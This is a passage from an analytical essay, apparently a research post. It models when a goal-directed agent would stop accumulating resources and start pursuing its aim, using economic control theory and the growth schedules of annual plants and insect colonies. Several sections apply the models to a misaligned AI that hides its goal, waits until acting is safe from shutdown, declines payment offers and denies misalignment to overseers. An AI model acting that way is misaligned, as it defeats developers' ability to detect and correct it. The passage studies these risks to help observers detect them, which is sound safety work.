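Suppose the agent cuts the reinvested share steadily, from all of its output in year 85 to none in year 95. It would then spend about 7,800 units over the century, only 4 per cent less than under the best policy. Around year 90 the shadow price is not far from 1, so putting some output to the wrong use reduces the total only slightly. Premise 4 of the argument about AI is only that the AI acts close to the best policy. An AI could meet that condition and take ten years to switch, which would give observers much more time to notice.

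How late the agent switches also depends on the return α and the length of the period T, because it waits for a fraction 1 − 1/(αT) of that period. With a return of 3 per cent instead of 10, it switches in year 67, when its capital has grown only about sevenfold. With a return of 1 per cent, it should spend everything from the first day. In general, the agent never accumulates if T is 1/α or less. Calogero's factory owner likewise sells all her output from the start if her horizon is short.

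Measured by growth in capital, however, the switch comes as late as possible, because capital stops growing when the agent stops reinvesting. In the example with a 10 per cent return, capital doubles in the last seven years before the switch, so in year 83 it is still only half its final size.

### Without a final date

We found the date of the switch by counting back from year 100. Many agents have no fixed end date, and without one the model behaves very differently.

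Suppose the agent still earns 10 per cent on its capital but can operate for ever, and discounts future spending at 5 per cent a year. If it stops reinvesting now and spends its output from then on, the plan is worth 2 units of spending today. If it waits 50 years first, the plan is worth 24 units, and if it waits 100 years, 297. Each extra year of waiting raises the value by about 5 per cent, so whatever date the agent picks, a later one would be better. But an agent that always waits never spends anything, which is the worst possible policy.

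Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle of the same kind that the philosopher John L. Pollock published in 1983. Pollock imagines a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever and asks when we should drink it. Whichever day we choose, it would be better to wait another day, but if we never drink the wine, we waste it.

This agent has no best policy to be close to, so premise 4 has nothing to refer to. We can't use the agent's goal, return and patience to predict when it would switch to spending. Something else would have to settle the date, such as a limit on how far ahead it can plan. A constant yearly risk from waiting can also settle it, because the risk adds to the 5 per cent discount rate. If the risk is 4 per cent, the total is 9 per cent, which is below the return, so waiting longer is always better. If the risk is 6 per cent, the total is 11 per cent, and the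 agent should spend from the first day. With a constant return and no final date, then, the agent should spend at once if the total is above the return, has no best date if it is below, and does equally well on any date if they are equal.

What Border calls the transversality condition rules out endless saving. It requires the value of the agent's capital, discounted to today, to shrink towards zero over time. If the condition failed for some firm, its owner could do better than her original plan by running the firm for a very long time, then selling it and keeping the surplus. In the hundred-year problem, the corresponding condition is that capital is worth nothing at the final date.

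### When returns diminish

Returns are unlikely to stay constant forever. A firm that has already built on the best sites will usually earn less from its next factory, and the same is probably true of an agent that owns a large part of the economy.

Suppose that output is √k instead of αk. An extra unit of capital then adds 1/(2√k) to yearly output, which is 0.5 at the starting capital of one unit but only 0.05 at 100 units. At the same 5 per cent discount rate, a permanent income is worth 20 times its yearly amount. When capital is 25, one more unit adds 0.1 a year, which is worth 2. The agent gives up only one unit of spending to get it, so it should reinvest. When capital is 400, one more unit adds only 0.025 a year, which is worth 0.5, so the agent should spend the unit instead.

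The break-even point is where the extra yearly output from investing one more unit equals the discount rate, a rule Border derives for a general class of investment problems. Here that means 1/(2√k) = 0.05, so k = 100. An agent that starts with one unit and reinvests everything has (1 + t/2)² units after t years, so it reaches 100 after 18 years. It then stops reinvesting and spends 10 units a year forever.

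The best policy is now a threshold rule in the strict sense. Whatever the date, the agent reinvests everything when its capital is below 100 and nothing when it is above 100. Economists call such a plan a *most rapid approach path*, because the agent gets to its target as fast as it can and stays there. Michael Spence and David Starrett analysed these paths in 1975.

The target depends heavily on the agent's patience. If the discount rate is 1 per cent, the agent waits until its capital reaches 2,500, which happens in year 98. At 20 per cent it waits until 6.25, which takes three years, and at 50 per cent or more it doesn't wait at all. Someone who knew exactly how fast an agent could grow, but not how patient it was, could be wrong about the date of the switch by nearly a century. An agent that starts with more capital than its target also has no accumulation phase, however patient it is.

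The agent can also switch from reinvesting everything to reinvesting only part of its output. Border's firm loses some of its capital to wear and tear each year. If the loss is 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is also 5 per cent, the target falls to 25 units of capital. The agent reinvests everything until it reaches the target, which takes a little over nine years. From then on, it has to spend a quarter of its output on upkeep to stay there, and the other three-quarters go to its goal. As with the mountain road, the shadow price then stays at its critical value.

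### Why the goal drops out

None of these calculations depends on what the agent wants. Suppose one agent gets fifty paperclips for each unit it spends, and another gets a million digits of pi. For the first agent, a unit of output is worth fifty paperclips if spent and 50p if reinvested, and the fifty cancels when we compare the two. In the hundred-year problem, both agents reinvest everything until year 90, so, as in premise 1, nothing they do before then tells them apart.

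But the cancellation depends on the price of the goal staying the same. The cost of computing might fall by 10 per cent a year, for example, while the price of land rises by 5 per cent. The best date for the agent that wants digits of pi then moves from year 90 to year 93, while an agent that wants a nature reserve switches earlier, in year 86. The two agents look alike until year 86, when an observer who sees one of them start spending can rule out digits of pi as its goal.

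The result also depends on the agent valuing nothing that happens before the switch. Suppose the agent that wants a nature reserve could hold some of its capital as forest, which returns 8 per cent instead of 10, and would enjoy the forest in the meantime. Holding one unit as forest for the first year would reduce output by 0.02 units. At a shadow price of 8,100, that would reduce later spending on the reserve by about 160 units. In year 80, the same choice would reduce it by only about 0.05 units. A patient agent with fast-growing capital therefore has strong reason to suppress its minor preferences at first, but that reason weakens as the switch approaches. If it has such preferences, they may begin to show some years before it spends anything on its main goal.

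A high shadow price outweighs only preferences that the agent is willing to trade off. It has no effect on absolute refusals, so Thorstad's objection about the bank robbery still applies.

### Goals that need different resources

The model's most doubtful assumption may be that there is only one kind of capital. If agents need different resources, such as a steelworks and a data centre, and can't easily exchange one for the other, they will start buying different things straight away.

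In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a more general reason to doubt that different goals lead to the same behaviour. He finds some biases among agents with randomly chosen desires, including biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. But a bias only makes some choices more likely than others across the whole range of possible desires. The reinvestment model requires every agent to make the same choice, and they do so because the model assumes they all have the same thing to invest in.

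I think the best reply, based on the model's own logic, is that agents can want the same resources at the beginning even if they need different ones at the end.

 Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a boat can both hold shares until they are ready to buy.

Another of Calogero's examples shows how this would work. An economy has one sector that makes machines and another that makes consumer goods. Adding a machine to either sector raises that sector's yearly output, and the planner wants as much consumption as possible by a final date. Under the best plan, every new machine goes into the machine-making sector until 2/α years before the end, and into consumer goods after that. With the earlier numbers, the change comes in year 80.

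If we replace consumer goods with paperclips or digits of pi, the first eighty years stay the same. The paperclip agent and the pi agent eventually need different equipment, but both begin by making machines that can make more machines. The change in what they build is as sudden as before, but it comes ten years earlier than in the simple model. Output for the goal grows gradually, rising in a straight line from year 80, so after one year it has gained only a twentieth of what it will gain by year 100. An observer who watched what kind of equipment the agent was building would therefore learn about its goal well before one who waited for large numbers of paperclips.

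General-purpose assets also have an advantage that grows with time. Suppose a general asset grows by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and a specialised one, which the agent will eventually need, grows by 9 per cent. After 90 years the general asset is about two and a half times the size of the other, so the agent should choose it even if converting it at the end would lose half its value. After 20 years the general asset is only 22 per cent larger, and the agent should choose the specialised one if conversion would lose more than 18 per cent. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for agents with long horizons, provided they can convert their assets at all. Computing power bought on an open market is much easier to convert than a position of trust in one particular company.

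### Goals that don't grow with spending

The model also assumes that progress toward the goal is proportional to spending. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The shadow price supplies one in the reinvestment model, though not one that suits every goal. It measures how much a unit of capital promotes the goal by the extra spending that unit makes possible.

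Suppose an agent wants to spend 100 units on a monument by year 100 and has no use for more. It could reinvest everything until about year 26 and then pay for the monument slowly out of its output. It could also wait until three weeks before the deadline, when its output would be large enough to pay for the whole monument in the time left. Every switching date in between works equally well, so the model doesn't determine whether the agent will act early or late. A slight preference for an early start, or a slight fear of losing its capital, would bring the switch forward by decades.

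All these agents also have to keep the same goal for as long as they save. Bostrom says almost any agent has reason to keep its goals, but Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If they are right, an agent might plan for a distant switch without having an instrumental reason to make sure it will still have the same goal then.

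Expecting to lose its goal would change the agent's timing surprisingly little. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each year of permanently losing its goal, and it values only spending on that goal. The calculation is the same as for the goal whose price rises by 5 per cent a year, so the agent should still wait until year 86. By then its capital has grown about 5,500-fold, but the chance that it still has the goal is only about one in 74. It accepts those odds because its payoff is linear, which means the five-thousandth unit of spending counts as much as the first.

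## Curved payoffs and gradual spending

Most people's goals instead have *curved* payoffs, meaning each further unit spent adds less than the one before. The first weekly hour someone spends on her garden makes a large difference, but a forty-first changes very little. If she saved all her gardening for one final year, most of the work would hardly improve the garden.

The agent again has a 10 per cent return and a hundred years to run, and values the last year as much as the first. Its payoff each year now depends on that year's spending, c, and one more unit of spending is worth c^(−θ), where θ measures how strongly the payoff curves. At θ = 0, every unit is worth the same, as in the linear model. Doubling the year's spending lowers the worth of one more unit by about 7 per cent at θ = 0.1, by half at θ = 1 and by three quarters at θ = 2. The agent may now spend its capital as well as its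 output.

### How much to spend each year

A unit that the agent saves for a year grows by about 10 per cent. The agent therefore gains by moving spending to next year until one more unit of spending is worth about 10 per cent less next year than this year, which cancels the return. Along the best path, then, the value of one more unit falls at the rate α. That value is c^(−θ), so spending must grow at the rate α/θ. This is 10 per cent a year when θ = 1 and 5 per cent when θ = 2. When θ = 0.1, spending multiplies by 2.7 every year.

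The Hamiltonian gives the same answer. It is now the year's payoff plus p × (αk − c), and its graph against c is a hill instead of a straight line. The hill peaks where one more unit of spending adds exactly p, the shadow price, to the year's payoff. As p falls smoothly, the peak moves towards higher spending without jumping.

The growth rate doesn't settle how much the agent spends to begin with. For that, its capital today must be just enough to pay for all its remaining spending. Spending grows at α/θ, but money set aside for a later year earns α in the meantime, so the cost today of each later year's spending grows at the difference, g = α(1/θ − 1). Adding up the cost over the s years that are left gives

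k = c × (e^(gs) − 1)/g,

and the share of capital that the agent spends each year is therefore

c/k = g/(e^(gs) − 1).

When θ = 1, g is zero, every remaining year costs the same today, and the share is 1/s. The formula is a special case of one that the economist Robert Merton derived in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969) for a saver with risky investments. The figures below come from putting a 10 per cent return into the formula, and the paper gives none like them.

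| Years left | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.0005% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.07% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 1.6% | 5% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.8% | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 100% | 103% |

These are yearly rates, so they can pass 100 per cent when less than a year's spending remains. The share grows without limit as the end approaches. Merton concluded that this was not a mathematical error, because the agent's spending stays finite while its capital shrinks to nothing.

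At θ = 1 the goal is visible from the start. An agent with a million dollars puts $10,000 into it in the first year and about twice as much seven years later, and its behaviour never switches. At θ = 2 the agent starts by spending 5 per cent of its capital, and that share barely changes for fifty years. Slight curvature hardly helps an observer, because at θ = 0.1 the agent spends a ten-thousandth of its capital with ten years left, a hundredth with five years left and well over half with one year left.

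A curved payoff makes the change in spending gradual whether or not the agent may spend its capital. If the agent with θ = 1 can't spend its capital, its first ninety years stay exactly the same. It spends a tenth of its output at the start, half in year 80 and all of it from year 90 on. The linear agent in the reinvestment model couldn't spend its capital, but its switch would still be sudden if it could. It would wait until the last day and then spend about 22,000 units at once.

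An observer who tracked only the agents' wealth would miss most of this, because the agents differ much more in what they buy while they are growing richer. Capital peaks in year 86 when θ = 2, year 90 when θ = 1 and year 97 when θ = 0.1, so every agent grows richer for most of the century and then runs its fortune down, a pattern Merton calls "hump saving".

### Goals that can wait for the first unit

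Every agent in the table spends something from the first day, because c^(−θ) grows without limit as spending approaches zero. This is a strong assumption, since the first tree in a nature reserve may be worth more than the thousandth but still have only finite value.

Suppose instead that one more unit of spending is worth 1 when the agent spends nothing, and that this value halves with every 69 units of yearly spending. Starting with one unit of capital, the agent spends nothing on its goal until year 67. It then raises its yearly spending by about 10 units each year until the century ends. Its behaviour changes late but gradually, and before year 67 nobody could distinguish it from a linear agent. If it had started with 1,000 units, it would have spent some of them on the first day, so a goal of this shape stays hidden only while the agent has little capital.

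### Curvature shows in investments too

Merton's saver also chooses how much to put into a risky asset, and the best fraction of her wealth is the same at every age and every level of wealth. It equals the asset's extra return over a safe one, divided by θ times the variance. If shares return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, the best fraction is 1/θ. A saver with θ = 1 puts all her wealth into shares, one with θ = 2 puts in half, and one with θ = 0.1 borrows to hold shares worth ten times her wealth.

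Premise 1, that the best behaviour before the switch is the same whatever the goal, therefore fails for goals whose payoffs curve differently. The agents' accounts would differ on the first day. A reader would learn from them how strongly the payoff curved but not what the agent wanted, because an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants digits of pi hold the same shares if their payoffs curve equally.

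Curvature also affects which agents become rich. Suppose three agents start with one unit of capital each, earn the same safe 10 per cent, and have curvatures of 0.1, 1 and 2. By year 80 they own about 2,980, 600 and 35 units, so the agent closest to linear owns 83 per cent of the total. Near-linear goals might therefore be rare among agents in general but common among those with the most resources, which could do the most harm.

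### The turnpike

Agents with different goals may also change course gradually because they need different equipment at the end but the same equipment in the middle. In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that a planner with a long horizon should hold the fastest-growing mix of capital in the middle years, whatever mix she finally wants. They compared this mix to a turnpike, a fast toll road. A driver on a short trip keeps to minor roads, but on a long trip she does better to join the turnpike, even if it lies out of her way, and leave it close to her destination.

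No result in control theory comes closer to premise 1. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove an exact version for problems in which the costs are quadratic. Let D₀ and D₁ be the distances of the starting point and the destination from the turnpike. At time t, the distance of the best path from the turnpike is at most

C × (D₀ + D₁) × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))).

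The constants C and ν depend on how the system works but not on the length of the journey or where it starts and ends. The first exponential shrinks as the agent joins the turnpike, and the second grows as it leaves.

Suppose an agent's machinery can differ from the common mix by some number of steps, x. Each year it incurs a penalty of x² for being off the common mix, plus 25 times the square of the speed at which it changes x, which makes ν 0.2. If it has to finish 100 steps away, the best path is about 2 steps off the turnpike twenty years before the end, 14 steps off with ten years left, 37 with five and 82 with one. The distance grows by 22 per cent every year, so the agent does not leave the turnpike in any particular year.

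How much warning an observer gets then depends on how precise her instruments are. If she can detect a difference of 10 steps, she notices the departure about eleven and a half years before the end, or twenty-three years before if she can detect a single step. Each tenfold gain in precision adds eleven and a half years of warning, whether the journey lasts a century or a millennium. On longer journeys, the departure comes after a larger fraction of the journey has passed, but it is no more abrupt.

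Halfway through the century, two agents heading 100 steps in opposite directions would be less than a hundredth of a step apart. Premise 1 would then be very nearly true. But the theorem assumes that the agents have the same costs along the way and differ only in where they must finish. An agent that cares what happens in the meantime may have a different turnpike, and an agent with a short horizon may never join one. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2014) covers problems with more complicated dynamics, but there the guarantee is only local, so it may fail for an agent that starts or finishes far from the turnpike.

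An agent that is only approximately optimal could still leave abruptly. Trélat and Zuazua describe a cruder plan that reaches the turnpike in one unit of time, stays exactly on it, and leaves with one unit remaining. In the example, leaving in the last year costs about five times as much as leaving optimally. That extra cost doesn't grow with the horizon, so it might be negligible to an agent with a long horizon and a great deal else at stake.

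### What it costs to change course

The speed of the departure in this example depends on the penalty for changing quickly. If the penalty is 100 times the square of the agent's speed instead of 25 times, ν falls to 0.1. Ten years before the end, the agent is then 37 steps from the turnpike instead of 14, so an observer sees more of the change sooner.

Economists call such costs *convex* because they rise more than in proportion to speed. If converting n machines in one year costs n², converting 100 machines in one year costs 10,000, while converting ten a year for ten years costs 1,000. Training costs can also be convex, because a firm that doubles its workforce in a month has few experienced people to teach the new ones.

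A *fixed* cost has the opposite effect. If a factory has to close for every refit, and the closure costs the same however many machines the owner converts, she should convert many at a time. Suppose the ideal mix of machines drifts by one point a year, a mismatch of x points costs x² a year, and each refit costs 36. The best plan is to refit every six years and move the mix six points each time, which takes it three points past that day's ideal. The factory then changes in sudden jumps even though the owner's aims drift smoothly, but the first jump needn't come late.

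*On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* (Cooper and Haltiwanger, 2006) found that a mixture of convex and non-convex costs best fitted data from individual plants, so real firms seem to face both. An AI might face lower convex costs than a firm because it can copy software much faster than a firm can train people. It might therefore redirect its effort in days.

Discovery is like a fixed cost for a misaligned AI, because its developers may shut it down however little it has spent on its goal. An AI with θ = 1 would like to put 1 per cent of its resources into paperclips straight away. If it would lose the other 99 per cent by doing so, it should spend nothing until it can spend safely. So curvature makes an AI's goal visible early only if the AI can survive acting on it in a small way.

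### Which goals are curved

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by a final date has a linear goal. If it instead cared less about each further paperclip than about the one before, its goal would be curved, but it should behave in exactly the same way if nothing can go wrong. The plan that makes the most paperclips in total is best for any agent that prefers more to fewer. Curvature spreads spending over time only when each year counts separately, as it does for an agent that cares for living animals, since food in year 90 is no use to an animal that starves in year 10.

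The payoff's curvature in total spending does matter if the agent may lose its capital. Suppose an agent has 100 units and can spend them now or reinvest them. Reinvestment multiplies them by 100 half the time and loses them the other half. An agent with a linear payoff reinvests everything and ends with 5,000 units on average. If the payoff is instead 1 − e^(−X/100), where X is total spending, the agent should spend about 95 units now and reinvest the other 5. It accepts a much lower average total so that it is sure to spend something.

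An agent whose goal is linear in paperclips values each one equally, but its payoff can still be curved in money. If producing faster means using poorer ore and more expensive factories, each further paperclip in a given year costs more than the last, so the agent should begin some production early.

Many goals have a cap beyond which more spending adds nothing. The agent that wanted a monument for 100 units could start spending at almost any time, but a yearly cap determines the start date. Suppose a nature reserve needs 5 units a year for upkeep and gains nothing from more. An agent that starts with one unit of capital and wants as many years of full upkeep as possible saves until year 39, then pays 5 units a year until the end. If the upkeep is 50 units a year, the agent starts paying in year 62, and if it is 500, in year 83. The switch is sudden in each case, but it comes earlier when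 the upkeep is lower.

Other goals are all-or-nothing. Half a space telescope is useless, so an agent that wants one costing 1,000 units should save until it can pay the full price. Starting with one unit and earning our usual return, that takes 69 years. Premise 2 is safest for goals like this, because spending less than the full price achieves nothing. But such a goal can also lead an agent to take unusual risks while saving. If it reached its deadline with only 400 units, it should stake them all on a 40 per cent chance of 1,000. An agent with any of the curved payoffs in the table would refuse that bet, so premise 1 would fail before either agent had bought anything for its goal.

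### What shape an AI's goals might have

Tests of current language models give mixed evidence about the shape of their payoffs. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality and which fits a linear payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception to this trend toward risk neutrality. It was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise finds that models that reason before answering tend to pick the option with the higher expected value.

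Models' answers to questions about feelings vary widely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how good or bad nine trained models said it would feel to gain or lose between 20p and £12. Doubling the amount made the rating at most 29 per cent stronger. If the ratings were payoffs, θ would lie between about 0.63 and 0.99, and an AI's goal would show decades before the end.

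The choices are probably the better guide, because the argument about AI concerns what an AI does, not how it rates outcomes. But they are choices about tokens in a made-up game. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model might turn down a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more tokens, and their tests don't separate the two. The gambles also pay out at once, so they give no evidence on whether a model would spread its spending over time.

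Developers might be able to choose the shape of an AI's payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AIs to have a strongly curved payoff in resources, whatever else they want. Its example is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this payoff would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe, so its developers could pay it about ten cents a day not to rebel. They would have to offer more than half the universe to a misaligned AI with a linear payoff and the same 50 per cent chance of taking over.

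Payment would also remove the obstacle that discovery creates, because the developers would let the AI spend its money on whatever it liked, after some vetting. The AI could then act on its goal in a small way and survive, and its purchases would reveal its goal. Forethought adds that such an AI would be extremely reluctant to make risky investments, so it could hardly build up a fortune. The proposal depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and a very powerful AI may not think so. It also depends on whether a preference learned from small gambles holds when the prize is control of the world. Forethought's early experiments suggest that it would hold largely, but imperfectly.

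A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether the plan would remove "warning shots" (failed rebellions that alert people to the danger). A risk-averse AI won't attempt a rebellion that would probably fail, so its first attempt might come when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that revealed its misalignment in return for payment would give a similar warning without the damage. That is true of an AI that accepts the offer, but a misaligned AI with a nearly linear payoff would turn it down and claim to have nothing to reveal, which is also what an aligned AI would say.

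## Annual plants and wasp colonies as a test

An annual plant has a single growing season to make seed. Each day it can turn the sugar from its leaves into seed, or into more leaves, stems and roots, which will help it make more sugar later. A factory owner who can reinvest her output faces nearly the same choice, and biologists have studied the plant's version for more than fifty years. Natural selection favours the growth schedules that leave the most descendants, so if the theory is right, real schedules should be close to the best ones, even though plants don't plan.

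Cohen (1971) found in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time* that when the season's length is fixed, the best schedule is to put everything into vegetative growth (leaves, stems and roots) until a certain day and everything into seed after it. Suppose leaves make up half of the plant's vegetative weight and each gram of leaf produces 0.1 grams of new material a day. A gram of vegetative growth then produces 0.05 grams a day, so it takes 20 days to produce its own weight in new material. With fewer than 20 days left, the plant does better to make a gram of seed directly.

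Cohen also lets the plant move some of the material in its leaves into seed at the end. If it can recover 40 per cent of the leaf weight, each gram of growth returns 0.2 grams in this way and has to earn only the other 0.8, so the switch comes 16 days before the end. In general, the plant should switch at

T − 1/(RL) + r/R,

where T is the end of the season, R is the daily production per gram of leaf, L is the leaves' share of the vegetative weight and r is the share of leaf weight that the plant recovers.

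Macevicz and Oster (1976) applied the same reasoning to insect colonies that last one season, such as those of many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees. A mated queen starts the colony in spring and raises workers, which gather food and help raise more workers. Later the colony raises *reproductives* (males and new queens), and the new queens start the next year's colonies. Macevicz and Oster found that a colony should raise only workers at first and then only reproductives. Macevicz's thesis, *Optimal time-energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, puts the switch about one generation before the end of the season if returns don't diminish as the colony grows.

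| Reinvestment model | Annual plant | Annual insect colony |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Leaves, stems and roots | Workers |
| Return on capital | New material per gram of growth per day | Young raised per worker per day |
| Spending on the goal | Seed | New queens and males |
| Final date | End of the growing season | End of the season |

Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both*, account for worker deaths, which the basic reinvestment model ignored. A new worker is worth raising as long as she will help to raise more than one surviving reproductive before the season ends, since the colony could have raised one reproductive instead. In their example the season lasts 200 days, each worker can provide for 0.035 young a day, and 1.5 per cent of workers and 1 per cent of reproductives die each day. The colony should switch from raising workers to raising reproductives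 on day 169. If workers and reproductives died at the same rate, the formula would reduce to T − 1/c, where c is the number of young per worker per day. This is the reinvesting agent's rule with c in place of α, and it gives day 171.

Evidence from annual plants and wasp colonies can test whether selection produces switches that are complete (premise 2) and late (premise 3). It can't test premise 1, that agents with different goals behave alike before the switch, because every plant and colony has the same "goal" of leaving descendants.

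### Longer seasons and later switches

There is good evidence that colonies grow first. Poitrineau and colleagues note that social insect colonies generally raise only workers at first. The length of this period also varies with climate, roughly as the theory predicts. The European sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, for example, raises one brood of workers before its reproductives in the north of its range and as many as three in southern Europe (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007, *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*).

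At the other extreme, a very short season should leave no time for an accumulation phase. Mitesser and colleagues cite research on another sweat bee, *Halictus rubicundus*, which is social in many places but solitary in a high-altitude population, where females raise reproductives from the start. Climates differ in more than season length, so these comparisons aren't a controlled experiment, but they would be hard to explain if the timing were unrelated to the time available.

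### How sharp the switch is

The second prediction fits the evidence much less well. Macevicz and Oster thought that field observations supported a complete switch, but later researchers often found colonies raising workers and reproductives together. Greene's 1984 study of vespine wasps (hornets and yellowjackets) explicitly tested the model, and Mitesser and colleagues list it among seven works that report such overlap in wasps, along with two on bumblebees and four on sweat bees. These thirteen works aren't a random sample of species, so they don't show how common overlap is. Mitesser and colleagues add that sufficiently detailed measurements hardly exist.

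Their best data come from five *L. malachurum* colonies near Würzburg, Germany, which researchers observed daily. The colonies raised workers and reproductives together for about 11 days. The bees forage on only about 50 days, roughly half their season, so the overlap took up more than a fifth of their working time. In the simple model, a colony with this species' survival and productivity has only about eight days in total to raise reproductives.

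Daily records of single colonies matter because averages can hide sudden switches. If ten colonies each switch completely, but on different days, their combined output changes gradually. The Würzburg data rule out this explanation because the overlap occurred within colonies.

In bumblebees, the apparent date of the switch depends on whether the observer counts eggs or adults. Johansson, Arce and Gill (2023), in *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies*, define the "switch point" as when the queen starts laying eggs that will become reproductives. In the common species *Bombus terrestris*, a worker takes about 22 days to develop from egg to adult, so workers keep emerging for about three weeks after the queen stops laying worker eggs. An observer who counts only adults will therefore notice the switch about three weeks late. Johansson and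 colleagues assume a sharp switch to keep their model simple, so the model isn't evidence that the switch is sharp.

An experiment on another bumblebee, *Bombus impatiens*, suggests how a colony might time its switch without forecasting the season. In *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee*, Amsalem, Santos and colleagues (2025) moved all the eggs, larvae and pupae from five colonies into five others and left six colonies alone. The colonies with double the brood then produced significantly more new queens, regardless of how many workers they had. In a second experiment, they held 15 colonies at either 30 or 90 workers for 54 days and found no effect on reproductives (new queens and males). But only one colony produced any new queens, so this experiment could hardly have detected an effect on queen production.

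If the amount of brood is the trigger, a cue inside the nest serves the same function as the shadow price does for Border's manager. Such a cue needn't start the production of males and new queens at the same time. Amsalem and colleagues note that males can appear earlier than new queens, and that some colonies specialise in one or the other.

The all-or-nothing prediction is harder to test in plants. Fox (1992), in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*, argues that it follows from an assumption that vegetative and reproductive functions are independent. A green seed pod that makes sugar while its seeds grow, for example, breaks this assumption. Fox's companion paper, *The Effect of Time-Varying Mortality and Carbon Assimilation*, finds that changes in death rates and carbon uptake during the season can alter both the predicted date of reproduction and the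 number of separate reproductive periods.

In a model from *Optimal allocation patterns and optimal seed mass of a perennial plant* (2011), an annual plant switches to flowering once in ordinary conditions but several times if it suffers heavy, repeated losses, such as from grazing. A plant that flowers, stops and flowers again may therefore be following the best schedule.

### When the last day is uncertain

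The models so far assume a season of fixed length, but frost or drought can end the season early. Cohen noted in 1971 that when the season's length is random, the best transition is gradual, and it becomes more gradual as the length varies more. King and Roughgarden (1982) examined this case in detail in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*.

To see why, suppose a plant has enough material for 100 seeds, and the frost will come either very soon or a month later, with equal chances. Material that the plant puts into leaves is wasted if the frost comes soon, but if the frost comes late, the leaves yield four seeds for every seed the plant gave up to grow them. Suppose also that one seed in a hundred grows into a new plant, and that each frost hits the whole population at once.

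| Share put into seed | Seeds if frost is early | Seeds if frost is late | Average | Growth of the family line over one early and one late year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 200 | × 0 |
| One third | 33 | 300 | 167 | × 1 |
| Half | 50 | 250 | 150 | × 1.25 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 200 | 133 | × 1.33 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | × 1 |

Putting everything into leaves gives the highest average yield, but the family line dies out in the first year with an early frost. Each year's numbers multiply the last year's, so a good year can't make up for a year with none. The line that does best over many years puts two thirds of its material into seed and uses the rest to keep growing leaves.

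The multiplication turns a linear payoff into a curved one. Long-run success depends on the average of the logarithm of the yield, and the first seed of a bad year adds far more to the logarithm than the hundredth. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction*, find that the schedule that maximizes this average is graded in random environments. It produces fewer seeds on average than the best schedule for average yield, but its yield varies less and its risk of extinction is lower. If only average yield mattered, the plant in the example should put everything into leaves, and its behaviour would be all-or-nothing despite the uncertainty.

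Uncertainty may also change only the date of the switch. Suppose the late frost comes sooner than before, so that leaves yield only 1.5 seeds for every seed given up. A plant certain of a late frost should still grow leaves, because 1.5 is more than 1. If early and late frosts are equally likely, the plant should put everything into seed immediately, so the switch is earlier but still complete. In this example, a mixture of leaves and seed is best only if leaves would yield more than two seeds for each one given up.

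Mitesser and colleagues found the same two stages when they calculated the best schedule for *L. malachurum*. If the season was equally likely to last any length from 40 to 60 days, the colony should still switch completely from workers to reproductives, but earlier than in a season of exactly 50 days. If the range was 35 to 65 days, the colony should raise both together for a time. A complete switch already offers some protection, because a colony that has begun raising reproductives will have produced some even if the season ends a few days early.

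The calculated mixture of workers and reproductives doesn't always change smoothly. If every season length is equally likely, a colony in a highly variable climate should first raise a burst of reproductives just before the earliest date on which the season might end. It should then return partly to raising workers, and finally raise only reproductives. The early burst protects the colony against the shortest possible season, so growth is then worth the risk again.

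Seasons near Würzburg don't seem to vary enough in length to explain the observed overlap. Mitesser and colleagues used German weather and flowering records to estimate that season length has a standard deviation of at most about 5 days. With that much variation, the best schedule has no overlap if all lengths within the range are equally likely, and less than 5 days of overlap if the lengths follow a bell curve. The bees' overlap was more than twice as long.

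*Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (2022) concludes instead, from its own plant models, that a complete switch can't serve as the baseline when lifetimes fluctuate. The disagreement may come partly from how short the shortest seasons can be. In Mitesser and colleagues' model, overlap appears sooner when season lengths follow the bell curve. That curve allows a season of a single day, and a colony that has raised no reproductives by then leaves no offspring.

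For premise 2, an uncertain final date is enough to make the best switch gradual if a very bad outcome is possible and the payoff is curved. With less uncertainty, the best switch comes earlier but is still sudden.

### Crowding and the cost of replacing workers

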